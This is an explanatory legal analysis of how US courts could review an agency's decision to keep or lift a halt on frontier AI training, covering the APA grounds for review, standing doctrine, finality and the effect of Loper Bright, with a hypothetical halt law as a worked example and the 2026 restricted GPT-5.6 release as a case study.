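# How US courts could review decisions to keep or lift a halt on frontier AI

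## What a court reviews when an agency keeps or lifts a halt

A halt on frontier AI is a binding government order that stops the training, release or operation of the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, a federal agency would probably decide later whether development may resume, and a company or group harmed by that decision could usually ask a federal court to review it. Courts conduct most reviews of this kind under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that sets how federal agencies must act and when courts may set their actions aside.

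A judge hearing a challenge to an agency's decision on a halt reviews whether the agency had the power to make the decision, reasoned properly from its evidence, and respected the Constitution. The judge does not decide afresh whether frontier AI has become safe enough to build. If the agency fails on any of the three points under review, the court can set the decision aside, so a lawsuit can change when training restarts even though the judge is not trying to choose the date.

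### How an agency decides, and how its decision reaches a court

Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. A statute typically assigns an agency a task, specifies what the agency may require or forbid, and attaches conditions, such as a finding the agency must make before it acts. Congress often leaves these conditions vague, sometimes on purpose, and the agency must work out what they mean in practice.

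An agency acts mostly through rules and orders. A rule applies to future conduct and usually covers a whole class of people or companies, while an order settles a particular matter, such as one company's application. Before adopting a rule, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposal and takes written public comments. Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, part of the APA, then requires it to issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. An order on an application usually requires less procedure. If the agency denies the application, it must still give prompt notice and, unless the denial is self-explanatory or merely confirms an earlier one, briefly state its grounds.

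Courts normally review only the administrative record, which consists of the documents and evidence the agency had before it when it decided, such as applications, test results, comments and staff analysis. A developer that obtains a reassuring safety test the week after the agency turns it down cannot ordinarily show it to the judge and has to take it back to the agency. The government's lawyers also cannot ordinarily defend a poorly supported decision with studies the agency never considered.

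A challenger can usually get into court. The Supreme Court applies a "strong presumption that Congress intends judicial review of agency action", according to *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* (2024) by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. Some statutes name the court that hears challenges. Where a statute does not provide for lawsuits, a challenger can generally still sue in a federal district court under the APA, according to the Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* (2020). The challenger must ordinarily wait for final agency action, which means a completed decision with legal consequences.

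Section 703 of the U.S. Code also allows a riskier challenge, which few developers would want to attempt. A company that ignored a halt and then faced a civil or criminal enforcement case could argue in its defence that the halt was unlawful, unless Congress had given it an adequate and exclusive chance to sue earlier.

### US law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no general federal statute lets an agency halt frontier AI development. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the administration controls the release of new models anyway, "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". The Center is a liberal policy group and a sharp critic of this president, but the administration does not claim a general licensing power in its own documents. The president's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed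 any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, an older power, to force two Anthropic models out of public use.

The White House accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 did not fill the gap. In *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, CBS News (2026) calls its contents voluntary safety standards, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but a company that missed the deadline would break its promise without breaking the law.

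Voluntary arrangements give courts little to review. In June, OpenAI restricted the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. A company that agrees to such a request has no order to challenge. The Center for American Progress regards such arrangements as de facto licensing. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models and to guarantee access to the courts whenever the executive uses it.

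Pending bills would create such a power. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills, including a discussion draft, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. A bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

### The worked example

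No US halt law exists, so this example uses a hypothetical one. Suppose Congress passes a statute that lets an agency halt all training above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation used to train one model) until it finds that there are "adequate safeguards". The statute does not define that phrase or set a deadline for answering applications. It also has no provision on court review, so the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs.

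In variant A, the halt begins on 1 March. On 1 June a developer applies to resume training. On 1 September the agency refuses, and the only reason it gives is that two of five safety evaluations are inconclusive, meaning they neither reveal a danger nor rule one out. The developer sues.

In variant B, the agency lets the developer resume, and a public-interest group sues to reinstate the halt. In variant C, Congress never passed the halt law, and the agency imposed the halt under an older, general statute that does not mention AI.

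### Four kinds of decision

An agency can impose a halt, refuse to lift it, lift it, or leave a request unanswered. All four can count as "agency action", which the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text) defines to include rules, orders, licenses and sanctions, as well as the "denial thereof, or failure to act". Courts treat the four differently, largely because a successful challenger gets a different remedy in each case.

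A halt that covers every developer above the threshold is probably a rule. One that names a single company is an order and also a sanction, which the APA defines to include any "prohibition, requirement, limitation, or other condition affecting the freedom of a person". Challenging the halt itself is the most direct way to resume training through a lawsuit, because a developer that wins is free to train again if the court cancels the halt, at least until the agency issues a new one.

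A developer gets less by suing over a refusal. In variant A, a court that cancelled the refusal of 1 September would leave the halt of 1 March in force. The application would go back to the agency, which could grant it or refuse again with better reasons. The legal route also depends on what the developer requests. A developer that wants permission for itself is asking for something close to a license, since the APA's definition of a license includes any "statutory exemption or other form of permission". A developer that wants a general halt lifted for everyone would instead use the right under section 553 to petition for a rule's repeal.

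When the agency lifts a halt, the developer has no reason to sue, so any challenge has to come from someone else, as in variant B. If that challenger wins, the halt normally comes back, but a training run could start before the challenger even files suit. A new rule ordinarily takes effect no sooner than thirty days after publication, but U.S. Code section 553 exempts any rule that "relieves a restriction", so an agency could lift a general halt immediately.

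When an agency does not reply to a request, a court has no decision to cancel and no statement of reasons to examine. Section 555 requires an agency to conclude a matter presented to it "within a reasonable time", and section 706(1) allows a court to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". A developer who wins such a case usually gets only an answer, which may be a refusal. If the agency in the example had still not replied by 1 September, the developer would have had a weak case, because three months is a short time for a technical decision on which Congress set no deadline.

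### The grounds for setting a decision aside

Section 706(2) of the U.S. Code lists six grounds on which a court must "hold unlawful and set aside" a decision that an agency has made. These grounds sort fairly well into the questions of power, reasoning and constitutional limits.

| Question for the court | Ground in section 706(2) | How it could arise in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency have the power? | (C) action beyond statutory authority; (A), in part, action "not in accordance with law" | Variant C: the older statute does not reach AI training |
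| Did it reason properly? | (A) arbitrary or capricious action, or abuse of discretion | Variant A: no explanation of why two inconclusive evaluations justify refusal |
| | (D) failure to follow required procedure | A general halt issued without public comment and without a valid excuse |
| | (E) lack of substantial evidence, after a formal hearing | Only if Congress had required such a hearing |
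| | (F) facts that do not support the action, where the court may try the facts itself | Very unlikely |
| Did it respect the Constitution? | (B) action contrary to a constitutional right or power | A developer's claim that the halt takes its property or restricts its speech |

An agency that skips a required comment period commits a legal error even if its reasoning is sound. This section still groups procedure with reasoning because the required steps exist mainly to put evidence and objections in front of the agency before it decides.

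The substantial-evidence ground in (E) applies mostly to trial-like proceedings, which an agency must hold only when a statute calls for a decision on the record after a hearing. Even if a halt law called for one, the agency might not have to hold a trial-like proceeding, because section 554 exempts "proceedings in which decisions rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". An agency could argue that a decision resting on five safety evaluations falls within this exemption. A developer would reply that deciding what to do about an inconclusive result takes judgment beyond the tests themselves. The developer's argument looks stronger, at least on the facts of variant A.

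Courts review an agency's reading of a statute more strictly than the policy choices Congress has left to the agency. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means. From 1984 they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule called Chevron deference, but the Supreme Court abolished it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that policy choices left to an agency remain subject to arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a court checks whether the agency reasoned adequately from the record but does not decide the matter afresh.

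The refusal in variant A could fall on either side of that line. The developer might argue that "adequate safeguards" means safeguards with no known failure, so an inconclusive evaluation is no ground for refusal. That is a claim about what the statute means, and the judge would decide it independently. Or the developer might accept the agency's reading but complain that the agency never explained why two unclear results should keep the halt in place. That complaint is about the agency's reasoning, and an adequate explanation in the record would defeat it. The developer's lawyers will therefore present as many points as they can as questions of meaning, the government's lawyers will describe the same points as technical judgments, and much may depend on which description the court accepts.

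Section 706 requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", under which a mistake that made no difference to the outcome is not a reason to undo the decision. If the agency had misread one of the two inconclusive evaluations, it would argue that the other was enough by itself. The refusal would probably survive if the agency had treated each evaluation as sufficient in what it wrote on 1 September, but it might not if the agency had relied on the two together.

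In variant B, the public-interest group would make the same arguments from the opposite side. It would say that the agency could not lawfully find "adequate safeguards" while two evaluations were inconclusive, or that it gave no good reason for discounting them. If the court reads the statute as leaving that judgment to the agency, the agency has as much discretion to grant permission to resume as to refuse it. A court might uphold either decision on the same record, provided the agency had explained its choice.

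## Who can sue, and which decisions can be challenged

To challenge a decision to keep or lift a halt, a plaintiff must have standing, and the decision must ordinarily be complete. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A developer that wants to resume training will usually meet both requirements. A citizen who wants the halt to stay will often lack standing, although supporters of the halt have more ways to get into court than the best-known cases suggest.

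### Developers, customers and competitors

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for standing to sue in federal court in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show an injury that is "concrete and particularized" and that has either happened or is imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it. Congress cannot waive the test, because the Court derives it from the Constitution. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* lost even though the statute they relied on let "any person" sue.

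In *Lujan*, the Court wrote that when the government regulates the plaintiff directly, there is "ordinarily little question" about injury, causation or redressability. Standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the plaintiff objects to how the government regulates someone else. That distinction is much of the reason developers can establish standing more easily than citizens.

In variant A of the worked example, where the agency refuses an application to resume training, the developer is paying for idle chips and cannot build its model. Winning would only send the application back to the agency, but that is enough under *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), where the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can have standing even if the agency might lawfully reach the same result again. The developer must still prove its losses. In *Western Radio Services Co. v. United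 States Forest Service* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that had produced no adequate evidence of concrete and imminent harm. A start-up with no money or hardware for a run above the compute threshold could fail for the same reason.

The developer's business partners also have a reasonable chance of being allowed to sue. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of California's rules for carmakers, because those producers sell less fuel when cars burn less. On the same day, in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.*, it let retailers challenge the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to authorize a manufacturer's e-cigarettes. A cloud company with a contract to host the halted training run, or a software firm that resells access to the developer's models, is in a similar position to those plaintiffs. A customer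 who only hopes the next model will be better has a weaker claim, because nobody knows what a model will do before a developer trains it.

A competitor could sue to restore a halt. If the agency let one developer resume and held back its rival, the rival's competitive position would weaken, which courts accept as an injury. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed two scientists who worked on adult stem cells to challenge funding for embryonic stem cell research because they would face more competition for grants.

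The competitor's interest must also arguably fall within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects. The D.C. Circuit applied that rule in *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1988) against waste-treatment firms that wanted stricter rules because they would bring in business. A rival AI company that wanted a halt only to slow a competitor could lose for the same reason. It would do better to argue that the agency had applied the "adequate safeguards" test unequally, but it would then probably want permission for itself rather than a halt for everyone.

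### Fear of catastrophe as an injury

In variant B the agency lets the developer resume, and a citizen who joins the suit fears that the new model could kill large numbers of people. Death is a concrete injury, and *Akins* accepted concrete harms that many people share, so it matters little that everyone else would suffer it too. The difficulty is showing that the harm is likely and imminent enough.

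*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is a serious obstacle. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups argued that a surveillance statute would expose their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court rejected the suit by five votes to four, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". For the plaintiffs to be harmed, the government would have had to target their contacts, choose this statute over its other powers, get approval from a special court, intercept the contacts' communications, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. The citizen in variant B relies on a similar chain, in which the developer completes the run, the model is dangerous, the safeguards fail, and the resulting harm reaches the citizen.

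The plaintiffs in *Clapper* had also spent money to avoid surveillance, but the Court held that they could not create standing by paying to avoid a harm that was not imminent. In a footnote, however, the Court acknowledged that earlier cases had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and later decisions treat such a risk as an alternative to certainty.

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is closer to variant B on its facts, because the Food and Drug Administration had loosened restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. Doctors who did not prescribe the drug sued to restore the old limits, and all nine justices agreed that the doctors lacked standing. The doctors could not show that the change would force them to take part in abortions or cause them other concrete harm, and their associations could not gain standing by spending money to oppose the agency. The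 Court accepted that this might leave nobody able to sue. A public-interest group challenging a decision to lift a halt would start in a similar position, although its members could claim that the decision endangered their own lives.

Lower courts have sometimes accepted an increased risk as an injury in itself. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit allowed an environmental group to challenge a rule permitting some uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would develop skin cancer because of the rule.

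That calculation works poorly for a catastrophe. Suppose each of a group's 500,000 members faces an independent risk of 1 in 200,000. The expected number of victims is 2.5, and the chance that at least one member is harmed is about 92 percent. If each member's risk instead comes from a single event that would kill everyone, the chance that at least one member is harmed stays at 1 in 200,000, however many people join the group.

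The D.C. Circuit set a stricter test a year later in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a case about tire-pressure warnings. Then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote that opinion, and as a justice he wrote *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, a plaintiff must show both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. A citizen would therefore need expert evidence about how dangerous the new training run is and how much the agency's decision adds to the danger from models that already exist or that foreign developers are building.

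*Baur v. Veneman* (2003) is more favorable to plaintiffs. The federal appeals court in New York let a consumer challenge a policy that allowed the sale of meat from cattle too sick to stand. The consumer feared catching a fatal brain disease that inspectors had not yet found in American cattle. The court reasoned that the more severe the harm, the lower the probability a plaintiff needs to show. By that logic, even a small chance of human extinction could be enough to sue. But the court tied its decision to food and drug safety and decided the case ten years before *Clapper*.

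A state may have a better chance of being allowed to sue than a citizen. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Massachusetts could sue the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court gave the state "special solicitude" and wrote that the "risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". That is the most helpful sentence in the case law for someone who wants to keep a halt, but Massachusetts was already losing coastline that it owned. A state suing over AI would need a comparable present loss, such as the cost of defending its computer networks against attacks carried out with models that the AI regulator had cleared.

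States may also be losing their special treatment on standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), eight justices agreed that two states could not challenge federal immigration enforcement priorities, and Justice Gorsuch suggested that lower courts stop relying on "special solicitude" for states. The Court has not overruled *Massachusetts*, though. A state that wanted a halt lifted could also struggle to establish standing if its only injury were lower tax revenue from data centers.

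Recent appeals have gone against plaintiffs who feared broad environmental harm. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by children and young adults against presidential orders to increase fossil-fuel production. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) reports that the judges found the injuries too speculative to trace to the orders and the requested relief beyond a court's power to grant. A month later the Tenth Circuit (2026) held that landowners who objected to the lack of an environmental review had shown no injury. Neither ruling is binding precedent. The young plaintiffs also challenged a broad policy, whereas the citizen in variant B objects to one identifiable decision.

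### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, acting without a lawyer, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva built by the European laboratory CERN. They feared, among other things, that it could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2008), dismissed the suit because American involvement in the project was too limited for NEPA to apply.

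In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit affirmed on the different ground that Wagner lacked standing. He had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and a "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. The judges added that the United States had not caused the alleged danger, because it had only observer status on CERN's council and did not control the collider. A ruling would not have stopped the collider, because CERN was not a party to the case.

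Only the point about injury would carry over to variant B, because there a US agency decides whether training may resume, and restoring the halt would stop the training. The citizen could probably produce stronger evidence than Wagner had, since some leading AI researchers consider catastrophe a real possibility. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent, but its short treatment of the injury question suggests how a judge might dismiss a poorly supported case.

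Law professor Eric Johnson argues in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that courts should not avoid such disputes. If judges always find procedural reasons not to rule, Johnson writes, the scientific community's judgments about its own safety will never be subject to the law. The article lists artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that could lead to similar cases. Johnson points out that courts can order people to stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, and that in a 1946 case about a coal mine under a railroad, an appeals court wrote that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

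Johnson's difficulty is with how a judge would decide. One common approach multiplies the probability of a disaster by its cost. If extinction has infinite cost, a probability of exactly zero makes the risk worthless, while a probability of one in a trillion makes it infinite. Finite numbers are hardly better. The judge and scholar Richard Posner had put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting, and the chance of a disaster at an earlier American collider at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years, with research benefits of $2.1 billion and running and construction costs of $1.7 billion, the project came out $100 million behind:

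$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

Johnson changed the benefits to $3.0 billion and the discounted cost of extinction to $180 trillion, figures no less plausible than Posner's. With those changes, the same project had a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

Johnson thinks the usual tests for expert evidence fail as well. Judges ask whether an expert's theory can be tested, but only the disaster itself would decisively test the plaintiffs' theory. Judges also ask whether other scientists accept the theory, but the plaintiffs claim that those scientists have misjudged their own experiment.

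Johnson proposes that judges assess how likely the safety experts are to be wrong. A judge would look at how new and unstable the underlying theory is, whether the work could contain ordinary mistakes, whether groupthink has discouraged dissent, and whether the experts have a stake in the result. The reasoning draws on work by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who observed that an expert's estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound:

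P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an expert estimates a risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the expert's argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the expert's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

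CERN does badly on Johnson's test. Physicists argued in 1999 that foreseeable accelerators could not make black holes, but dropped that argument when new theories implied that accelerators could. In 2003 they argued that any such black holes would evaporate, and CERN later stopped relying on that argument too. Everyone who wrote the two main 2008 papers on the black-hole question had a CERN affiliation. Johnson nevertheless considers a disaster very unlikely and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the machine.

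Critics of the collider suit doubted that judges should be involved. In *When Worlds Collide* (2008), a post on the blog Simple Justice that predates Johnson's article, a lawyer complained that courts can barely handle the science of alcohol breath tests. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, in *But the World Might Explode*, opposed the suit as an attempted "judicial veto" of valuable research. Posner preferred a permanent expert body to inform public debate, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*.

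Johnson gives a fairly good answer to the complaint that courts lack competence, because judges assess conflicts of interest and institutional pressure all the time. The worry that objectors could use courts to veto projects is harder to dismiss. Johnson admits that courts could become tools of "frivolous objectors", but the proposed test has no clear threshold. Almost any ambitious project in a new field has committed scientists and unsettled theory, so if the collider fails the test, many harmless projects would too.

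A halt law would change the argument in two ways. It would supply the legal standard that the collider plaintiffs lacked; Johnson wrote that an injunction would have been a "slam dunk" if a safety agency had existed and CERN had broken that agency's rules. It would also have courts review a public agency's decision instead of judging the scientists directly. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) argues for review without deference when agencies act outside their role as regulators, such as when they run risky research themselves. A regulator that did not build the model deserves more trust than such an agency, unless its evidence consists mainly of the developer's own tests. Courts could then use Johnson's questions to test the agency's reasons, but the citizen would still have to establish standing first.

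### Final decisions, refusals and silence

A plaintiff with standing can still sue too early, before the agency's action is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The case concerned a wildlife agency's opinion that reservoirs needed more water to protect two species of fish. The opinion was formally only advice to another agency, but that agency risked penalties if it ignored the advice, so the Supreme Court treated the opinion as final.

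The refusal in variant A passes this test easily because the agency has answered the application and the developer is still barred from training. An email from agency staff saying that the two inconclusive evaluations "look like a problem" would not pass, nor would a request for a third round of tests. An agency could keep an application pending this way for a long time without ever issuing a refusal that a court could review.

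Courts cannot review some final decisions because the law leaves them to the agency's discretion. In the main case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, since agencies must choose how to spend limited resources. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for enforcement.

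*Chaney* would not shield the refusal in variant A from review, because "adequate safeguards" gives the court a standard to apply, though a vague one. It would not normally shield a formal decision to lift the halt either. But if a developer trained illegally and the agency chose not to prosecute, a citizen probably could not challenge that choice in court. An agency that wanted training to resume without a lawsuit might leave the halt formally in place and quietly stop enforcing it. Courts are more willing to review a general policy of non-enforcement than a single decision not to enforce, but an outsider challenging that policy would again need standing.

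A developer can challenge the agency's reasons after a formal refusal, but if the agency never answers, it can sue only over the delay. *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (*SUWA*, 2004) limits such claims. An environmental group argued that the government was failing to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can only compel a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. Answering an application meets that test because it is discrete and the APA requires it, but an order to supervise frontier AI properly would be too broad.

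Even where an agency must act, the court has to decide whether the agency has taken too long. Most courts use the six *TRAC* factors, from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). The table applies five of them to the worked example. The sixth is that a plaintiff need not prove bad faith.

| *TRAC* factor | Developer waiting for permission to train | Citizen waiting for an answer to a petition to restore the halt |
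|---|---|---|
| Is there a sensible reason for the time taken? | Yes, if the agency is still running or studying tests | Less clearly, if training continues and nobody is working on the petition |
| Did Congress set a timetable? | No | No |
| Are health and welfare at stake, or mainly money? | Mainly money, so courts tolerate more delay | Human life, so courts tolerate less |
| Would a faster answer disrupt other work? | Possibly, if other developers applied earlier | Possibly, if the same staff handle applications |
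| Whom does the delay hurt, and how badly? | The developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead | The public faces more risk, if the citizen's fears are right |

The factor on health and welfare favors the citizen, which is unusual in this area of law. A developer could reply that its model would speed up medical research, but that benefit would be indirect. Neither side should expect quick results. In *In re American Rivers* (2004), the D.C. Circuit found an unreasonable delay after a federal energy agency ignored a petition for six years. The court wrote, however, that a reasonable time is normally weeks or months. Courts occasionally move faster, as a Louisiana judge did for offshore drilling permits in *Ensco v. Salazar*.

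### GPT-5.6: a request that a company obeyed

The limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 shows how a government can delay a model without issuing a decision that anyone can easily challenge. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

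OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was taking a "short-term step" at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the default. The company called the arrangement voluntary. Shortly before the broader release, a White House official denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

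If that is accurate, the request was not final agency action, because OpenAI had no legal duty to obey it and faced no legal penalty for refusing. The D.C. Circuit ruled the same way on a similar request in *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003). Safety officials had sent a manufacturer a letter saying they intended to make a preliminary finding that its sprinklers were hazardous and asking it to take voluntary corrective action. The court held that the manufacturer could not yet sue, even though the letter put it under commercial pressure.

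The argument for review is that OpenAI had little real choice. The request came about two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, which the Center for American Progress calls an "implicit threat" to every other developer. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that a ban on mandatory licensing "means nothing" if officials can restrict any uncleared model after its release. Courts can look past an agency's label, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000). It reviewed a guidance document that EPA described as non-binding, because EPA treated it as binding in practice.

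OpenAI would need evidence that officials had tied the request to a threat, and the public record contains little. The government approved customers one by one, which looks like control, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report the company's milder description, in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. It is also unclear whom OpenAI could sue. The APA covers agencies but not the president or, generally, White House offices that only advise the president. The Commerce Department, whose staff tested the model, is plainly an agency, but the reported request came from the White House.

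Courts would have dismissed most lawsuits anyway, because the restriction lasted only 13 days and courts normally dismiss a case once the plaintiff has what it wants. They make an exception for short-lived actions that are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. OpenAI might qualify, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to go through the process again. He predicted that it would be "much smoother" for the next model (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). But a company that expects to negotiate with the same officials again has good reason not to sue them.

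A business outside the group of 20 would have had more reason to sue but a harder case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social-media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, partly because the platforms had also used their own judgment. An excluded GPT-5.6 customer could have cited OpenAI's statement that it limited access at the government's request, which is better evidence of causation than most of the *Murthy* plaintiffs had. The customer would still have had to show that the request was final agency action. On the public facts, a court would probably have declined to review the request under the APA. A developer that wanted a ruling would have to refuse the request and wait for an order.

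### Whether the rules favor ending a halt

The rules on standing favor a developer over an ordinary citizen, and the rules on timing help developers too. *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) held that the six-year limit for most APA suits begins when the plaintiff is injured, even if the agency issued its rule long before. The plaintiff, a truck stop that opened in 2018, challenged a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (Crowell & Moring, 2024) points out that new companies can therefore challenge old rules. A general halt could face a new challenge whenever someone founds an AI company, although a court that had already upheld the halt would probably uphold it again.

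Some plaintiffs have established standing by showing that they live or farm close to the danger. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (9th Cir. 2024), a citizens' group challenged an exemption that helped an aging California nuclear plant keep running. The court accepted that members who lived near the plant had standing, but ruled for the regulator. Farmers have also established standing in suits over engineered organisms by showing a risk to their own crops. Unlike these plaintiffs, a citizen worried about frontier AI usually cannot point to a place where the harm would occur, since a dangerous model could cause harm far from the data center where the developer trained it.

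A resident near that data center might get into court by pointing to a more ordinary injury. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near planned nuclear plants challenged a limit on compensation for a catastrophic accident. The Supreme Court gave them standing because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. It then considered their arguments about an accident, but upheld the limit. By analogy, a neighbor who would suffer noise and exhaust from the data center's generators when training resumed could try to challenge the decision to lift the halt.

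*Duke Power*, however, was a constitutional case. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that in a suit under the APA, the injury that gives a plaintiff standing must itself be one that the statute arguably protects against. If Congress wrote the halt law only to prevent catastrophes, the neighbor's injury from noise would probably not qualify. If the law also required the agency to consider the local effects of large training runs, the neighbor could probably bring the case that the worried citizen could not.

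## Who decides what the halt law means after Loper Bright

A plaintiff who gets into court will often argue that the agency has misread the halt law. Since *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference, the judge decides that question independently, although Congress can still give the agency some discretion. The outcome may therefore depend on how much discretion the judge thinks a phrase such as "adequate safeguards" gives the agency.

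### From Chevron to Loper Bright

Chevron deference began with a dispute over air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states count all the equipment at a plant as one source. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading, using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had, the court enforced Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court then accepted any reasonable agency reading, even one the judges would not have chosen.

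The test assumed that Congress wanted agencies to fill the gaps it left in statutes. The Congressional Research Service lists two more assumptions, that agencies know more than courts about the statutes they administer and that agencies are politically accountable for their policies.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers they had to carry on some voyages. Six of the nine justices voted to overrule *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts wrote that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, which the court must find for itself. He reasoned that Congress often creates ambiguity by accident, so ambiguity alone does not show that it wanted an agency to settle the matter. He also wrote that agencies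 have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities".

An agency's reading can still influence the judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which the Court reaffirmed, a judge gives the agency's view as much weight as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency deserve, which lawyers call Skidmore respect. If the AI agency wrote in March that three clear safety evaluations out of five would be enough, and in September demanded five, a judge would have reason to give its later reading less weight.

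An agency gets more than respect when the statute gives it discretion. As an example, the Supreme Court cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and expressly lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define that phrase. Other statutes let an agency fill in the details of a program, or limit it only by a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In these cases the court decides how far the discretion extends, then checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits.

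Section 706 still requires courts to defer to agencies on facts and policy. Roberts treated the lack of a similar requirement for questions of law as evidence that Congress wanted no deference on them. Whether an evaluation was inconclusive is a question of fact, and how much remaining risk to accept is a question of policy if Congress has left that decision to the agency.

The Court also preserved earlier rulings that had upheld particular agency actions under Chevron. A new halt law would have no such rulings. The older statute in variant C of the worked example, which does not mention AI, might have some, but they would not have settled whether the statute covers AI training.

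Judges sometimes struggle to separate law from fact. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), an agency had decided that a coal-burning railroad was not a "producer" of coal. The Supreme Court accepted that conclusion because Congress had specifically given the agency the decision, but it interpreted the phrase "other disposal" of coal in the same statute itself. A judge could likewise defer to the agency on one phrase in a halt law and interpret another independently.

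### Four phrases in a halt law

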